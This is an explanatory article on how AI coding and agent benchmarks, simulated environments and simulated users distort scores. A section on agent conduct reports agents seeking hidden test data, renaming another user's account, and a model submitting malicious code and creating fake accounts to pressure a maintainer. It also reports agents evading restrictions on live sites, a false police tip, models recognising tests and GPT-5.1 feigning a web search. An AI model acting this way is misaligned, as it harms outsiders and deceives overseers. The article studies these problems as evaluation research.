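The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task from the Open Library project whose instructions specified one space while the hidden test required two, so an agent that followed the instructions would fail. Adding requirements by hand can evidently create contradictions as well as remove them.

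Datacurve, which makes a competing benchmark called DeepSWE, had reached a similar conclusion in May. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random from each benchmark and ran ten model configurations three times on every task. A language model then judged whether each patch solved the problem. The table compares the audits, which measure somewhat different things.

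| Audit of SWE-bench Pro | What it examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, agents and a researcher | 731 tasks, after automated screening | 27.4% of tasks broken |
| OpenAI, software engineers | The same | 34.1% of tasks broken |
| Aggarwal and Hu | 731 tasks | 35% of tasks have overly strict tests |
| Datacurve | Patches for 30 tasks | 24% of correct patches rejected, 8.5% of wrong ones accepted |

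Datacurve found error rates of only 1.1% and 0.3% on DeepSWE. The company has an interest in this comparison, and its judge could also be wrong. But OpenAI reached much the same view of SWE-bench Pro when it had no competing benchmark to promote, and it had to retract its own advice.

Datacurve's rates can't apply equally to every agent. If c is the share of an agent's patches that are correct, its expected score is

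S = 0.76 × c + 0.085 × (1 − c)

An agent that was right half the time would score 42%, and one that was always right would score 76%, but the best score in OpenAI's report is 80.3%. Datacurve's small sample may have contained unusually strict tests, or the strongest agents may be better at producing the solution that the tests accept. Either way, we can't find an agent's true success rate by adding a fixed correction to its score.

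DeepSWE avoids the problem by using tasks written from scratch. According to Epoch AI, its 113 tasks are set in 91 open-source repositories, but nobody has submitted the solutions to those projects. Each task has a handwritten verifier that checks what the software does rather than how the agent wrote it. The instructions are shorter than those in SWE-bench Pro, although the solutions need about five times as much code.

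Only the environment of each DeepSWE task comes from a public artifact. People wrote the instruction and the verifier for the benchmark. In its July article, OpenAI also calls for new benchmarks built by experienced developers. Writing tasks this way should make the grading fairer, but it loses some of SWE-bench's original appeal, which was that somebody had needed the work done.

### Other kinds of request

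Even with fresh repositories and better tests, tasks derived from public artifacts leave out requests that don't end in a bug fix or a new feature, such as the questions about existing code that were common in SWE-chat.

*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues) covers some of this work with 284 tasks in 18 public repositories: 124 questions about code, 90 test-writing tasks and 70 refactoring tasks. In one question, a developer new to the monitoring tool Grafana asks how it prioritizes alerts when the system is overloaded. Reading the code isn't enough to answer, because the developer also asks to see the behavior in a running system.

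Professional engineers wrote the tasks and the yes-or-no criteria that a model uses for grading. The tests that an agent writes must also pass on working code and fail when the evaluators replace that code with an empty stub. GPT-5.4 in Codex scored highest, at 43.5%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, at 41.9%. Newer models have since replaced both. On the questions, GPT models tended to leave out part of the answer, while Claude models more often explained the code without running it.

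Ordinary tests can miss a lot even when they are fair, as the refactoring tasks show. Every model would have passed 60–80% of these tasks if judged only by whether the software still worked, but the best result was 48.6% with the other criteria included. Agents often moved code to a new place but left old definitions or unused imports behind. A SWE-bench-style verifier would accept that, though another developer would still have to clean it up.

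SWE-Compass stays closer to the original artifacts but still needs a good deal of invention. Its eight task types include code understanding, performance work and deployment. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5 write the questions about code from existing issues and patches. They created deployment tasks by removing or replacing some of the software that working configuration files depended on. These methods fill the missing categories, but they can't show which questions developers ask or how developers' configurations usually break.

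Both benchmarks therefore cover more kinds of work by adding authored material. SWE Atlas also keeps SWE-bench's single-message format.

### Artifacts outside coding

Research code has a similar selection problem. *DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) has 51 tasks based on papers published between 2008 and 2025. An agent gets a paper, its code and a new virtual machine, and has to set up the software so that one of the paper's experiments runs. The researchers first did this themselves and left out any project whose code was broken or whose data was no longer available. This guarantees that each task has a solution, but it excludes cases a scientist could easily encounter, where the right conclusion is that the published code no longer works.

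The best model, GPT-5.3-Codex, completed 51.0% of the tasks. In 102 of the 181 failures across five models, the agent stopped on its own before finishing the work, often after checking something easier than the paper's experiment. Wang and colleagues could detect this because they wrote a separate verifier for each task instead of relying on any tests that came with the code.

Competitions need less reconstruction because the organizers have already stated the problem, supplied the data and chosen a scoring rule. They offer many difficult tasks with clear results. But participants often publish their solutions afterward, so contamination is a concern here too. Competition tasks also don't test whether an agent can work out what the problem is and how to tell when it is solved, which many users leave to the agent.

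## What do simulated environments miss?

A simulated environment gives every agent the same starting conditions and lets it make mistakes without harming anyone. But it usually leaves out websites that change or block automated visitors, the records a business accumulates over years, and outsiders affected by the agent's actions. These gaps change scores and limit what researchers can learn from a test about an agent's conduct.

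### How the environments work

WebArena's sites run on open-source software that real websites also use. Zhou and colleagues put each site in its own container with its database. The shop has about 90,000 products, the discussion forum has 127,390 posts sampled from Reddit, and the code-hosting site has 300 repositories. The map covers only the northeastern United States, to save storage.

Evaluators reset a site by deleting its container and starting a new one from a saved image, which takes a minute at most. Zhou and colleagues also avoided CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that live sites use to block automated programs, by hosting the sites themselves.

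The verifiers usually check only the result. In one task, the agent has to ask on the forum whether a visitor needs a car in New York. A program opens the newest post and checks that it is in the New York section and contains the question.

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applied the same idea to a whole desktop computer. Its 369 tasks run in a virtual machine, a computer imitated in software, with programs such as the Chrome browser, LibreOffice and the image editor GIMP. A snapshot restores the machine to an earlier state, and a setup script can then download files and open windows so that the agent starts partway through somebody's work. The team wrote 134 checking functions, one of which inspects the browser's stored data to see whether the agent deleted Amazon's cookies.

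*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) simulates a small software company. Its internal network has GitLab for code, ownCloud for documents, Plane for project planning and RocketChat for messages. The data come partly from real software projects and partly from members of the research team who had worked in similar jobs. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, plays the agent's colleagues.

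Each task at this company has several checkpoints worth points. An agent earns up to half its score from its share of the points, and the other half only if it passes every checkpoint. An agent with 8 of 10 points therefore scores 40%. Building the 175 tasks took about 3,000 hours, or about 17 each, which helps explain why simulated companies are few and small.

| | WebArena | OSWorld | TheAgentCompany |
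|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Shop, forum, code host, store management, map and reference sites | Ubuntu desktop with ordinary applications | Internal network of a software company |
| Tasks | 812 | 369 | 175 |
| Other people | None who respond | None who respond | Colleagues played by a language model |
| What the verifier checks | Answers and the state of the sites | Final files, settings and application data | Checkpoints during and after the work |
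| Best early result | 14.4% (GPT-4, 2023) | 12.2% (GPT-4, 2024) | 30.3% (Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025) |
| Human result | 78.2% | 72.4% | Not measured |

### What the copies leave out

A copied website is usually tidier than the original. *WebForge* (2026), which describes a system for generating test websites, calls environments such as WebArena "sterile" and adds pop-ups, cookie notices and network delays to its own. But simulations that run real software already have some of these nuisances. In TheAgentCompany, some agents got stuck at a welcome message in ownCloud because they didn't click the button that closes it.

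Copies of websites can also look wrong or only partly work. For *WebHarbor* (2026), coding agents built replicas of 153 real websites, and volunteers checked them. In a pilot with 26 sites, 13 replicas had visual defects, such as pictures that didn't match their descriptions, and 14 had broken or shallow functions, such as buttons that did nothing. The volunteers sent such defects back for repair, but features such as interactive maps and live tickers remain approximations.

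Simulations also tend to skip logging in. WebArena signs the agent in automatically with a stored cookie. *WebHarbor* turned this off for four small models and put the username and password in the instructions instead. Success rates on 226 tasks fell by 1.8 to 4.9 percentage points, and the best model dropped from 28.8% to 26.1%. The effect could be larger on real services, where logging in may require a code sent to someone's phone or permission that the agent doesn't have. According to Epoch AI, most OSWorld evaluations leave out eight Google Drive tasks because Google accounts are too awkward to set up.

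The customer in WebArena's shop has placed more than 35 orders over two years. That is enough history to ask when they last bought shampoo, but a company's records go much further back and involve many more people. *WorkWorlds* (2026), which introduces a simulated company shared by many tasks, points out that TheAgentCompany has no history of past operations and doesn't reproduce the different views employees have. Each task also creates or resets its own environment, so an agent never has to deal with an earlier mistake, such as a misfiled document, in a later task.

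TheAgentCompany's simulated colleagues mainly supply information. Each has a profile with a name, a role, responsibilities and projects. An agent can fail by ignoring them, as one did when it asked a colleague whom to meet next, got a name, and ended the task without contacting that person. But the profiles, as described, don't give colleagues aims of their own, such as protecting a budget or getting their own request done first. A real colleague might refuse to help, reply two days later or object to the whole plan.

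Checking only the final state can also hide problems. Epoch AI notes that OSWorld doesn't penalize an agent for reaching the right state in an unexpected way. About 15% of its tasks need only a command line, and in another 30% an agent can replace much of the clicking with scripts. Allowing this is fair to agents that find a better method, but it makes the score a weaker guide to how well they handle software that can't be run from a command line or scripted.

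The final state can also look right even though something went wrong earlier. *SimVerity* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated smart-home tests with what equipment in real homes did. The simulator passed all 240 trials with lights, but a camera recorded 42 failures that lasted less than a second. A check made after the lights had settled would have missed them.

Designers can add some of the missing features. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), email, banking and team-chat sites hold records that fit a single user's history. New messages can arrive while the agent is working and change what it should do, and a simulated user can answer questions. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the 108 tasks, compared with 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a repaired version of the original benchmark.

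Most of that drop may be due to the tasks being longer. The median new task takes a person about 1.6 hours, while the original ones took about two minutes. Only 10 of the new tasks change partway through, and only six test whether the agent asks the user for help. On the 10 changing tasks, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 earned 45–46% of the partial credit, a little below the roughly 49% each earned overall.

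### The same agents on live sites and replicas

*An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tested six web agents on live websites. Its benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, has 300 tasks on 136 sites, and at least two people judged every attempt. OpenAI's Operator completed 61.3% of the tasks and Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 56.3%, but the other four agents completed only 28–31%. The developers of Operator and of Browser Use, one of those four, had previously reported success rates near 90% on another benchmark, WebVoyager.

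WebVoyager also uses live sites, so the gap is not between simulated and real websites. WebVoyager's tasks are easier than Online-Mind2Web's, and its automatic judge often accepted false claims of success. To test the difficulty, Xue and colleagues built a simple agent that searches Google and opens one of the results. It solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks but only 22% of a sample from Online-Mind2Web. The choice of tasks and judge can therefore change a score greatly even when all the websites are real.

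*WebHarbor*, published in November 2026, offers a more direct comparison by reporting four agents' success rates on WebVoyager's 15 live sites and on replicas of them.

| Agent | Live sites | Replicas | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 66.4% | 76.4% | 10.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 52.6% | 62.8% | 10.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 55.9% | 74.7% | 18.8 |
| Orchard-4B | 74.1% | 78.5% | 4.4 |

All four agents did better on the replicas than on the live websites, but their ranking stayed the same. The matching ranking is encouraging, though two unrelated rankings of four agents would match by chance one time in 24. At least one of the live scores also comes from an earlier paper, and the websites may have changed since then.

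*WebHarbor* attributes the gap to outdated tasks and blocked access on the live sites. It reports that 22% of WebVoyager's tasks were out of date. If all of those were impossible and counted as failures, an agent that could solve 76.4% of the working tasks would score 0.78 × 76.4%, or about 60%, on the live sites. Qwen3-VL-235B actually scored 66.4%. On the same assumption, outdated tasks could explain the entire gap for every agent except GPT-5.1. The gap may therefore be due more to outdated tasks than to agents struggling on real websites.

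Training results also suggest that the replicas capture much of what matters. A small model trained entirely on replicas scored 81.2% on WebVoyager's live sites, although none of those sites was in its training set. A model with the same starting point but trained on live websites scored 74.1%. Both figures exclude attempts that failed for reasons such as CAPTCHAs.

Leaving out blocked attempts makes sense when comparing agents, but a user whose agent is blocked still doesn't get the job done. Although Xue and colleagues removed sites with strong bot protection from Online-Mind2Web, bot detection still blocked about 38% of its tasks in the *WebHarbor* team's experiments. Websites may have strengthened their bot protection since 2025, or they may treat traffic from a research server differently from traffic from a person's own browser.

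The blocked and broken tasks also skew what a live benchmark tests. In one comparison of three agents, only 139 of Online-Mind2Web's 300 tasks were valid for all three, and 128 of those involved looking up information. In *WebHarbor*'s replicas, 31.8% of tasks require logging in and 35.6% make a lasting change, such as a booking or an edited profile. A simulation may therefore better test whether an agent can buy things and manage accounts, which live benchmarks mostly leave out.

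Live tests are hard to repeat as well. Xue and colleagues examined 650 tasks from an older collection and found that 47% were invalid or had outdated reference solutions. In October 2025, the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reported a best score of 42.3% on Online-Mind2Web, by GPT-5 in the SeeAct harness. That was well below Operator's earlier 61.3%, but the agents differed, and the websites and grading may have too. OSWorld has the same problem on a smaller scale, because about 10% of its tasks depend on live web data. One of them checks the exact internal structure of a TripAdvisor page, so a site redesign could make it impossible to pass.

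### An attempt at realistic business records

*τ^τ-Bench*, released by Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues in September 2026, is an attempt to supply the scattered records that most simulated companies lack. A coding agent has to build a customer-service agent for a business, and simulated customers then test the result.

The records start as written policies for an airline, a retailer, a telecom company and a bank. The researchers split each policy into single facts, such as the amount of a fee, and had language models spread these facts across handbooks, call transcripts, spreadsheets, email threads, screenshots and recordings. The 2,868 items contain more than 5.5 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process) in text alone. The researchers checked that an agent could still recover every fact and removed any rules the models had made up.

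Some tasks add other difficulties of a real project. The agent may have to ask a simulated client for requirements missing from the records, take over someone else's faulty code, or use a company system that doesn't work as documented. It also has to keep the cost of each customer conversation within a budget.

Across the 53 tasks, the best coding agent, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, scored 23.9%. Reference solutions scored 82.2%, but one of the benchmark's creators wrote them with a model's help and already knew all the facts, so that score doesn't measure ordinary human performance. The bank was by far the hardest client. Its policies contain 2,969 facts, and Opus 5 scored 5.9% on its tasks. When given all of the bank's roughly 1,700 files, the coding agents searched by keyword and opened fewer than 80 files each.

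The agents also asked the client very few questions. On tasks with requirements that only the client knew, attempts with no questions scored 16% on average, and those with at least four scored 50%. Stronger agents might ask more questions and also write better code, so the questions may not account for the whole difference.

These records look like a real company's, but they are more complete. Shi and colleagues made sure every fact is either in at least one item or known to the client, and they audited the collection for consistency. At a real company, some rules exist only as habits. The simulated client is also one person with fixed requirements, whereas a real project may have several people who disagree or change their minds. Like most authored tasks, the test ends at the first delivery.

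### Would agents behave the same way outside a test?

Simulations can reveal bad conduct as well as incompetence. In 17–42% of τ^τ-Bench runs, depending on the harness, reviewers flagged behavior close to cheating, such as looking for hidden test data. None of these attempts succeeded, because the environment didn't contain the data. In TheAgentCompany, an agent that couldn't find the right person to ask changed another user's name to that person's. In OSWorld 2.0, separate checks for side effects caught an agent uploading a software project that still contained a secret access key.

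These findings apply to deployment only if agents behave the same way there. An agent that recognizes a test might behave better than usual, or it might take more risks because it assumes nothing is real.

Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to tell tests from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect, while people scored 0.92. This shows that the model could usually tell the difference when asked, but not that it would consider the question unprompted or act on the answer.

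Newer models have shown more signs of knowing when they are being evaluated. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), reports an increase in these signs. Measurements based on what a model writes can miss cases where it recognizes a test without saying so.

### When a test affects real people

In July 2026, a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, affected a real software project. The model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, had internet access, and its safeguards against cyber misuse were off. According to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the model submitted malicious code to the project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting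 incident* (October 2026) calls the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

The model might have thought that everything it encountered was part of the test. To check, the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The rate of attacks didn't fall, even though the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. The model may not have believed this about the target, but the replay still makes innocent confusion a less convincing explanation. It also shows that a model's stated judgment can be a poor guide to its actions.

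Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay, but they also said more often that they were being tested. They may have become safer, better at recognizing tests, or both, so the lower attack rate alone doesn't show how they would behave in ordinary use.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude acted on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most of them, Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic considered the impact minimal, but after Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site on unsolved murders, the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026).

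Sealed environments would have protected the maintainer and the police, but they might have concealed the problem. An agent can misuse a police tip form in a simulation only if the designers thought to include one. Live access can expose behavior that nobody planned for, but it can also harm people who never agreed to take part. After its review, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This protects outsiders but makes the company rely more on simulations, which models are getting better at recognizing.

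OpenAI has tried to avoid part of this dilemma by building tests from real conversations. *Sidestepping Evaluation Awareness and Anticipating Misalignment with Production Evaluations* (2025) starts with past ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed. The researchers delete the last response, have a new model write its own, and use another model to check it for problems such as deception. The new response never reaches the user, so it can't mislead them. The test also looks like ordinary use, because everything before the new response is real, and OpenAI found that models were less likely to recognize it as a test than they were with conventional evaluations. The method revealed that GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for the answer.

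Doing the same for an agent that takes many actions is harder, because the agent needs the files, accounts and websites as they were during the original conversation, and usually nobody saved them all. Evaluators can imitate the missing parts, which brings back the gaps of a simulation, or let the agent use the real services, which again puts outsiders at risk.

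## What do simulated users miss?

A simulated user is a language model that plays the person an agent is serving. It lets researchers test an agent in conversation without paying people for thousands of trials. Simulated users tend to be more polite than real ones, reveal more at once and object less when the agent makes a mistake. This usually makes the agent's job easier, which can inflate its score, but simulators also make mistakes that can unfairly lower it.

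### A customer with a hidden script

The best-known test of this kind is τ-bench, which Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built at the company Sierra. It has 115 tasks set at an online shop and 50 at an airline. Each runs as follows:

1. A language model receives a script that describes a customer and what the customer wants. The agent never sees the script.
2. The model writes to the agent as that customer and answers its questions.
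3. The agent looks up and changes records with its tools, and has to obey a written company policy.
4. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the one correct final state. It also checks that the agent gave the customer any information the script asks for.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, January 2026) reproduces a script in which a customer has placed an order for more than $1,160 but has only $1,131 left on their card. The customer would like to split the payment. If that is impossible, they want to cancel the most expensive item or, failing that, switch everything to the cheapest version. Their last resort is to cancel the order. This fixed list of preferences lets a program check for a single correct result.

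*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that a simulated customer can't decline the goal, because the script fixes their willingness in advance. A real customer might lose patience and shop elsewhere.

The database check also cannot distinguish an agent that explains the policy and correctly refuses a request from one that does nothing useful, because both leave the database unchanged. *Veritas* found 24 airline tasks in the later τ²-bench whose reference solution changes nothing in the database.

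### People in the customer's place

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, March 2026) replaced the simulated customer with people. The researchers recruited 451 US residents online, gave them the scripts for all 165 τ-bench tasks and had them chat with an agent that used GPT-5.2. Three separate groups each covered every task, producing 495 conversations. Then 31 language models played the customer with the same agent.

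The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with one of them. That is the highest of 31 results, so the typical gap is smaller than 14 points.

Zhou and colleagues compared the customers' behavior along four dimensions. The table gives an example of each, with GPT-4o as the simulator.

| Dimension | Measure or example | People | GPT-4o |
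|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Messages of three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Communication style | Messages with a polite phrase | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Information pattern | Reply when asked for a name, ZIP code and order number | "Daiki Johnson 80273" | Full sentences with the name and ZIP code, and an explanation that the order number is missing |
| Clarification | Messages that express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
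| Reaction to errors | Messages that change approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In the "Daiki Johnson" task, which was to return an air purifier, the human user took eight turns and GPT-4o, simulating the user, took three. In an airline task, the agent opened the wrong booking, and the human user answered "Wrong reservation" and repeated it. In a similar mix-up, GPT-4o apologized, asked for help finding the right booking and told the agent to add three bags to the other one.

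The fourth dimension is the least certain because Zhou and colleagues counted words and phrases across all the customer's messages without checking whether the agent had just made an error. For example, a customer who writes "instead" may have changed their mind rather than be reacting to an error.

### The User-Sim Index

To compare simulators, Zhou and colleagues combined their measurements in the User-Sim Index (USI), which runs from 0 to 100. For each behavior, they compare the simulator's rate M with the human rate H:

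similarity = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

GPT-4o's polite phrases (49.0% against 15.3%) score 100 × 30.6 / 64.3, or about 48. Averaging such scores gives one number for each dimension, D₁ to D₄. The index adds two more components:

USI = (D₁ + D₂ + D₃ + D₄ + O + E) / 6

O measures how closely the agent's success rates with simulated users match its success rates with people, on tasks grouped by difficulty. E measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match the ratings people give in a survey after each conversation.

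The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while comparing the human groups with one another gave 92.7. More capable models weren't reliably better simulators. GPT-4o-mini scored 72.1, and the much stronger Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2. Zhou and colleagues repeated the test for five simulators with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent, and the ranking stayed largely the same.

A single index can hide the component that matters most for a benchmark. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the customer, the agent's success rates were off by 8.1 points on average across the difficulty groups, no more than the human groups differed from one another. Claude's USI was only 60.3 because it didn't write like a person. GPT-5.1 had a higher USI, 73.5, but the agent's success rates were off by 17.2 points when it played the customer. Someone choosing a simulator to estimate success rates should look at O before the total.

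### When the customer and the database disagree

People's judgments of whether the agent had succeeded often differed from the result of the automatic check. People judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that passed. Ratings of efficiency, smoothness and overall quality were almost the same whether the agent had passed or failed the check.

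The check may still be right in these cases. A customer may be delighted with a refund that the policy forbids, and can't see whether the agent entered the right item in the database. An agent can also pass by correctly refusing a request, which may leave the customer unhappy. The agent passed in 81% of the cases where people said a clearly explained policy had prevented success. τ-bench measures whether the agent did what the company wanted, so a company that also cares about its customers' experience needs another measure.

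A language model's survey answers can't replace people's. GPT-5.1 rated the agent much more human-like than people did and overestimated how willing they would be to use it again. It was slightly stricter about whether the task was complete.

### Why no single correction works

Seshadri and colleagues show why subtracting a few points from any score obtained with a simulated user wouldn't correct it, although the results so far suggest doing so. They used 18 of τ-bench's retail tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent, and recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. To choose the tasks, they ran the benchmark five times with GPT-4o also playing the customer, then picked three tasks at each possible success rate, from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 percentage points.

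The agent's average success rate was therefore 50% with the simulated customer and 45.2% with US participants, a difference of about five points. The gap was much larger within individual groups of tasks. On the hardest tasks, the agent never succeeded with the simulated customer but succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On the tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people. Subtracting five points from each group's simulated rate would still leave the estimate for the 60% group 16 points too high, and it would lower the estimate for the hardest group, which was already too low.

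Seshadri and colleagues summarize such differences with a calibration error, which is the average absolute gap between simulated and human success rates across the difficulty levels. For US participants it was 15.1 points, three times the difference between the overall averages.

Part of this pattern may come from how the tasks were chosen. A task counts as 0% if the agent fails all five attempts, but an agent with a true success rate of 20% will do that about one time in three. Such a task would probably look easier when retested, even with the same simulator.

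A cooperative simulated user can help the agent on one task but make another impossible by making a mistake. In *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), annotators found mistakes by the simulated customer in 40% of retail conversations and 47% of airline conversations. These mistakes prevented the agent from completing the task in 12% of retail conversations and 13% of airline conversations. In a newer telecom setting, where the environment tightly limits what the customer can do, 16% of conversations contained a mistake, and 6% contained one that prevented the agent from completing the task.

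The size of the error also depends on which model plays the customer. On all 115 retail tasks, GPT-4o as the agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. If two companies test their agents with different simulators, a gap of several points between the scores may not reflect any difference between the agents.

And it depends on the people. The table shows the US results by dialect.

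| Participants | Success with people | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| White speakers of Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| Black speakers of African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 points |

The difference in success remained after Seshadri and colleagues adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was largest among people over 55, at almost 19 points. Race and dialect coincide in this sample, so the study can't separate their effects. Among participants aged 18 to 34, the simulator represented Indian participants as poorly as speakers of African American Vernacular English, with a calibration error of 18.9 points for both. Differences in success between countries were not statistically significant.

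The reasons for failure differed too. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. The agent alone was to blame in 48.9% of the simulated conversations but only 24.5% of those with people. People more often caused the failure, for example by misunderstanding something or completing only part of the request. A developer who studies only simulated failures would work on the agent's execution and might never learn how it copes with a confused customer.

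### What role-playing can't show

In both studies, paid participants played customers by following a script someone else had written. Real customers have no script to misread, so using scripts probably adds to the failures blamed on users and lowers the human success rates. But a customer who has really lost money may be angrier and less patient than a paid participant. The studies don't show which effect is larger.

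Both studies cover only customer service. Zhou and colleagues warn that the results may not extend to coding, web browsing or research. Each study also had people talk to only one agent, and Seshadri and colleagues used GPT-4o, an old model by 2026.

τ-bench itself has errors. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) compared the airline tasks in τ²-bench with a revised version that Sierra released as τ³-bench. By March 2026, Sierra had made substantive changes to 29 of the 50 tasks, while the airline policy remained identical to the letter. People and simulators faced the same faulty tasks, so the comparison between them is more trustworthy than the success rates themselves.

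### Making simulated users more realistic

Rewriting the prompt is the easiest way to try to fix a simulated user, but it made one simulator less accurate overall. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and push back, then tested it on 50 tasks. Polite phrases fell from 44% of messages to 28%, closer to the human rate of 11%. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human rate of 6%. The USI dropped from 70.9 to 64.6, and the error in success rates grew from 18 to 29 points.

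Seshadri and colleagues had mixed results as well. Asking the simulator to be less polite brought its results closer to those of Indian and Kenyan participants and speakers of African American Vernacular English, but further from those of Nigerian participants and speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulator a typical name and a home city evidently doesn't reliably make it behave like people who live there, since this lowered the calibration error by 7.9 points for India but raised it by 8.6 for Kenya.

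Another approach is to train the simulator on what users write. Ordinary chat models are trained to be helpful assistants, which prepares them poorly to play a customer. UserLM was trained on real conversations between people and assistants. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) reports that assistants performed substantially worse with UserLM, which exposed weaknesses that cooperative simulators had hidden.

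A simulator that lowers an agent's score isn't necessarily more realistic, though. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, the agent did worse with UserLM than with people, but UserLM's USI was only 62.0, and it sometimes opened a conversation by introducing itself as the customer-service agent. Zhou and colleagues think UserLM and three other specialized models lowered success rates because they were bad at following a complicated script.

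Newer projects use more data and more stages of training. *MIMESIS* (2026) first trains a model to predict the next human message, using 21.2 million examples from 62 collections. It then trains the model on 2,155 conversations that people annotated turn by turn, and finally rewards it for realistic behavior. Before each message, the simulator writes a thought that the agent can't see.

A simulator that faithfully imitates ordinary chatbot users could still be far too agreeable to simulate the programmers in SWE-chat. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) uses about 130,000 chats, selected from a pool in which users criticized the assistant at least once in about 15% of conversations. The programmers in SWE-chat pushed back much more often.

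Some simulators can already pass for human in text. In *Evaluating Customer Simulators* (2026), raters judged real customer-service conversations more realistic than those from a Qwen2.5 simulator only 59% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

But Kantharuban and Mueller (2026) found in *CUEing User Simulators* that agents may not succeed and fail on the same tasks with a simulator as with people, even if the simulator writes like a person. Their system reads a recorded conversation, compresses the user's style and behavior into a list of numbers, and turns the list into written instructions for any language model. It can also generate new users by sampling new lists. In a test against 483 of the human conversations from Zhou and colleagues' study, the system reproduced the overall success rates and the agents' typical failures more faithfully than other systems that give the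 simulator a persona.

When the system imitates a particular person, its input includes that person's whole conversation with the agent. Kantharuban and Mueller train it to discard information about the task and its outcome, but some may still get through. The users it generates from scratch are a fairer test because they don't depend on the conversation they are meant to predict.

Zhou and colleagues recommend keeping simulators for broad comparisons and having people repeat a smaller set of tasks. The set should cover each domain and include easy and hard tasks, and researchers should report whether the agents' ranking stays the same. This check catches only large errors. With 100 human conversations and a success rate around 60%, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, which is small enough to notice a 14-point gap but too large to decide between two agents that are three points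 apart.

### Simulated programmers

Coding benchmarks have begun to add simulated users too. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) uses 25 tasks from each of SWE-bench Pro, DeepSWE and the refactoring part of SWE Atlas, but gives the full requirements to a simulated user instead of the agent. The user opens with a short, vague request, approves a reasonable plan and waits for code. It then inspects the agent's files and raises one problem at a time until it has handed over every requirement. The original verifier grades the final code.

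The researchers modeled this user on the "expert nitpicker", the most common type of user in SWE-chat. They also tried a neutral user that explains the requirements when the agent asks, and had two models play the nitpicker. The table shows the share of tasks solved.

| Agent's model | All requirements at once | Neutral user | Nitpicker played by Opus 4.7 | Nitpicker played by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
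| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 29.3% | 22.7% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.0% | 29.3% | 25.3% | 24.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% | 14.7% | 20.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% | 13.3% | 14.7% | 14.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 25.3% | 20.0% | 17.6% |

The strongest two models solved about half as many tasks when they had to learn the requirements in conversation. Most of that drop appears even with the neutral user, so the nitpicker's manner explains only a small part of it. The results also depend on which model plays the user. GPT-5.5 beats Opus 4.8 when Opus 4.7 plays the nitpicker, but loses when GPT-5.5 plays it. Each of the 75 tasks is worth 1.3 points, so some of these differences are noise.

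In a review of 287 failures, the most common causes were technical bugs and requirements that the agent had been given earlier but forgot. But about 12% of the labels marked requirements that the simulated user had never mentioned. In one task, the user asked for a function that takes two arguments, but the verifier called it with one. No agent could have inferred this from the user's request, but a real developer might have noticed the problem when trying the code.

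Raghavendra and colleagues show that a simulated session resembles a real one from SWE-chat, but they don't report how the agents did with real developers on the same tasks. The nitpicker is also only one of SWE-chat's user types. Other benchmarks, such as SWE-Together and SWE-WhatIf, base their simulated users on individual recorded sessions.

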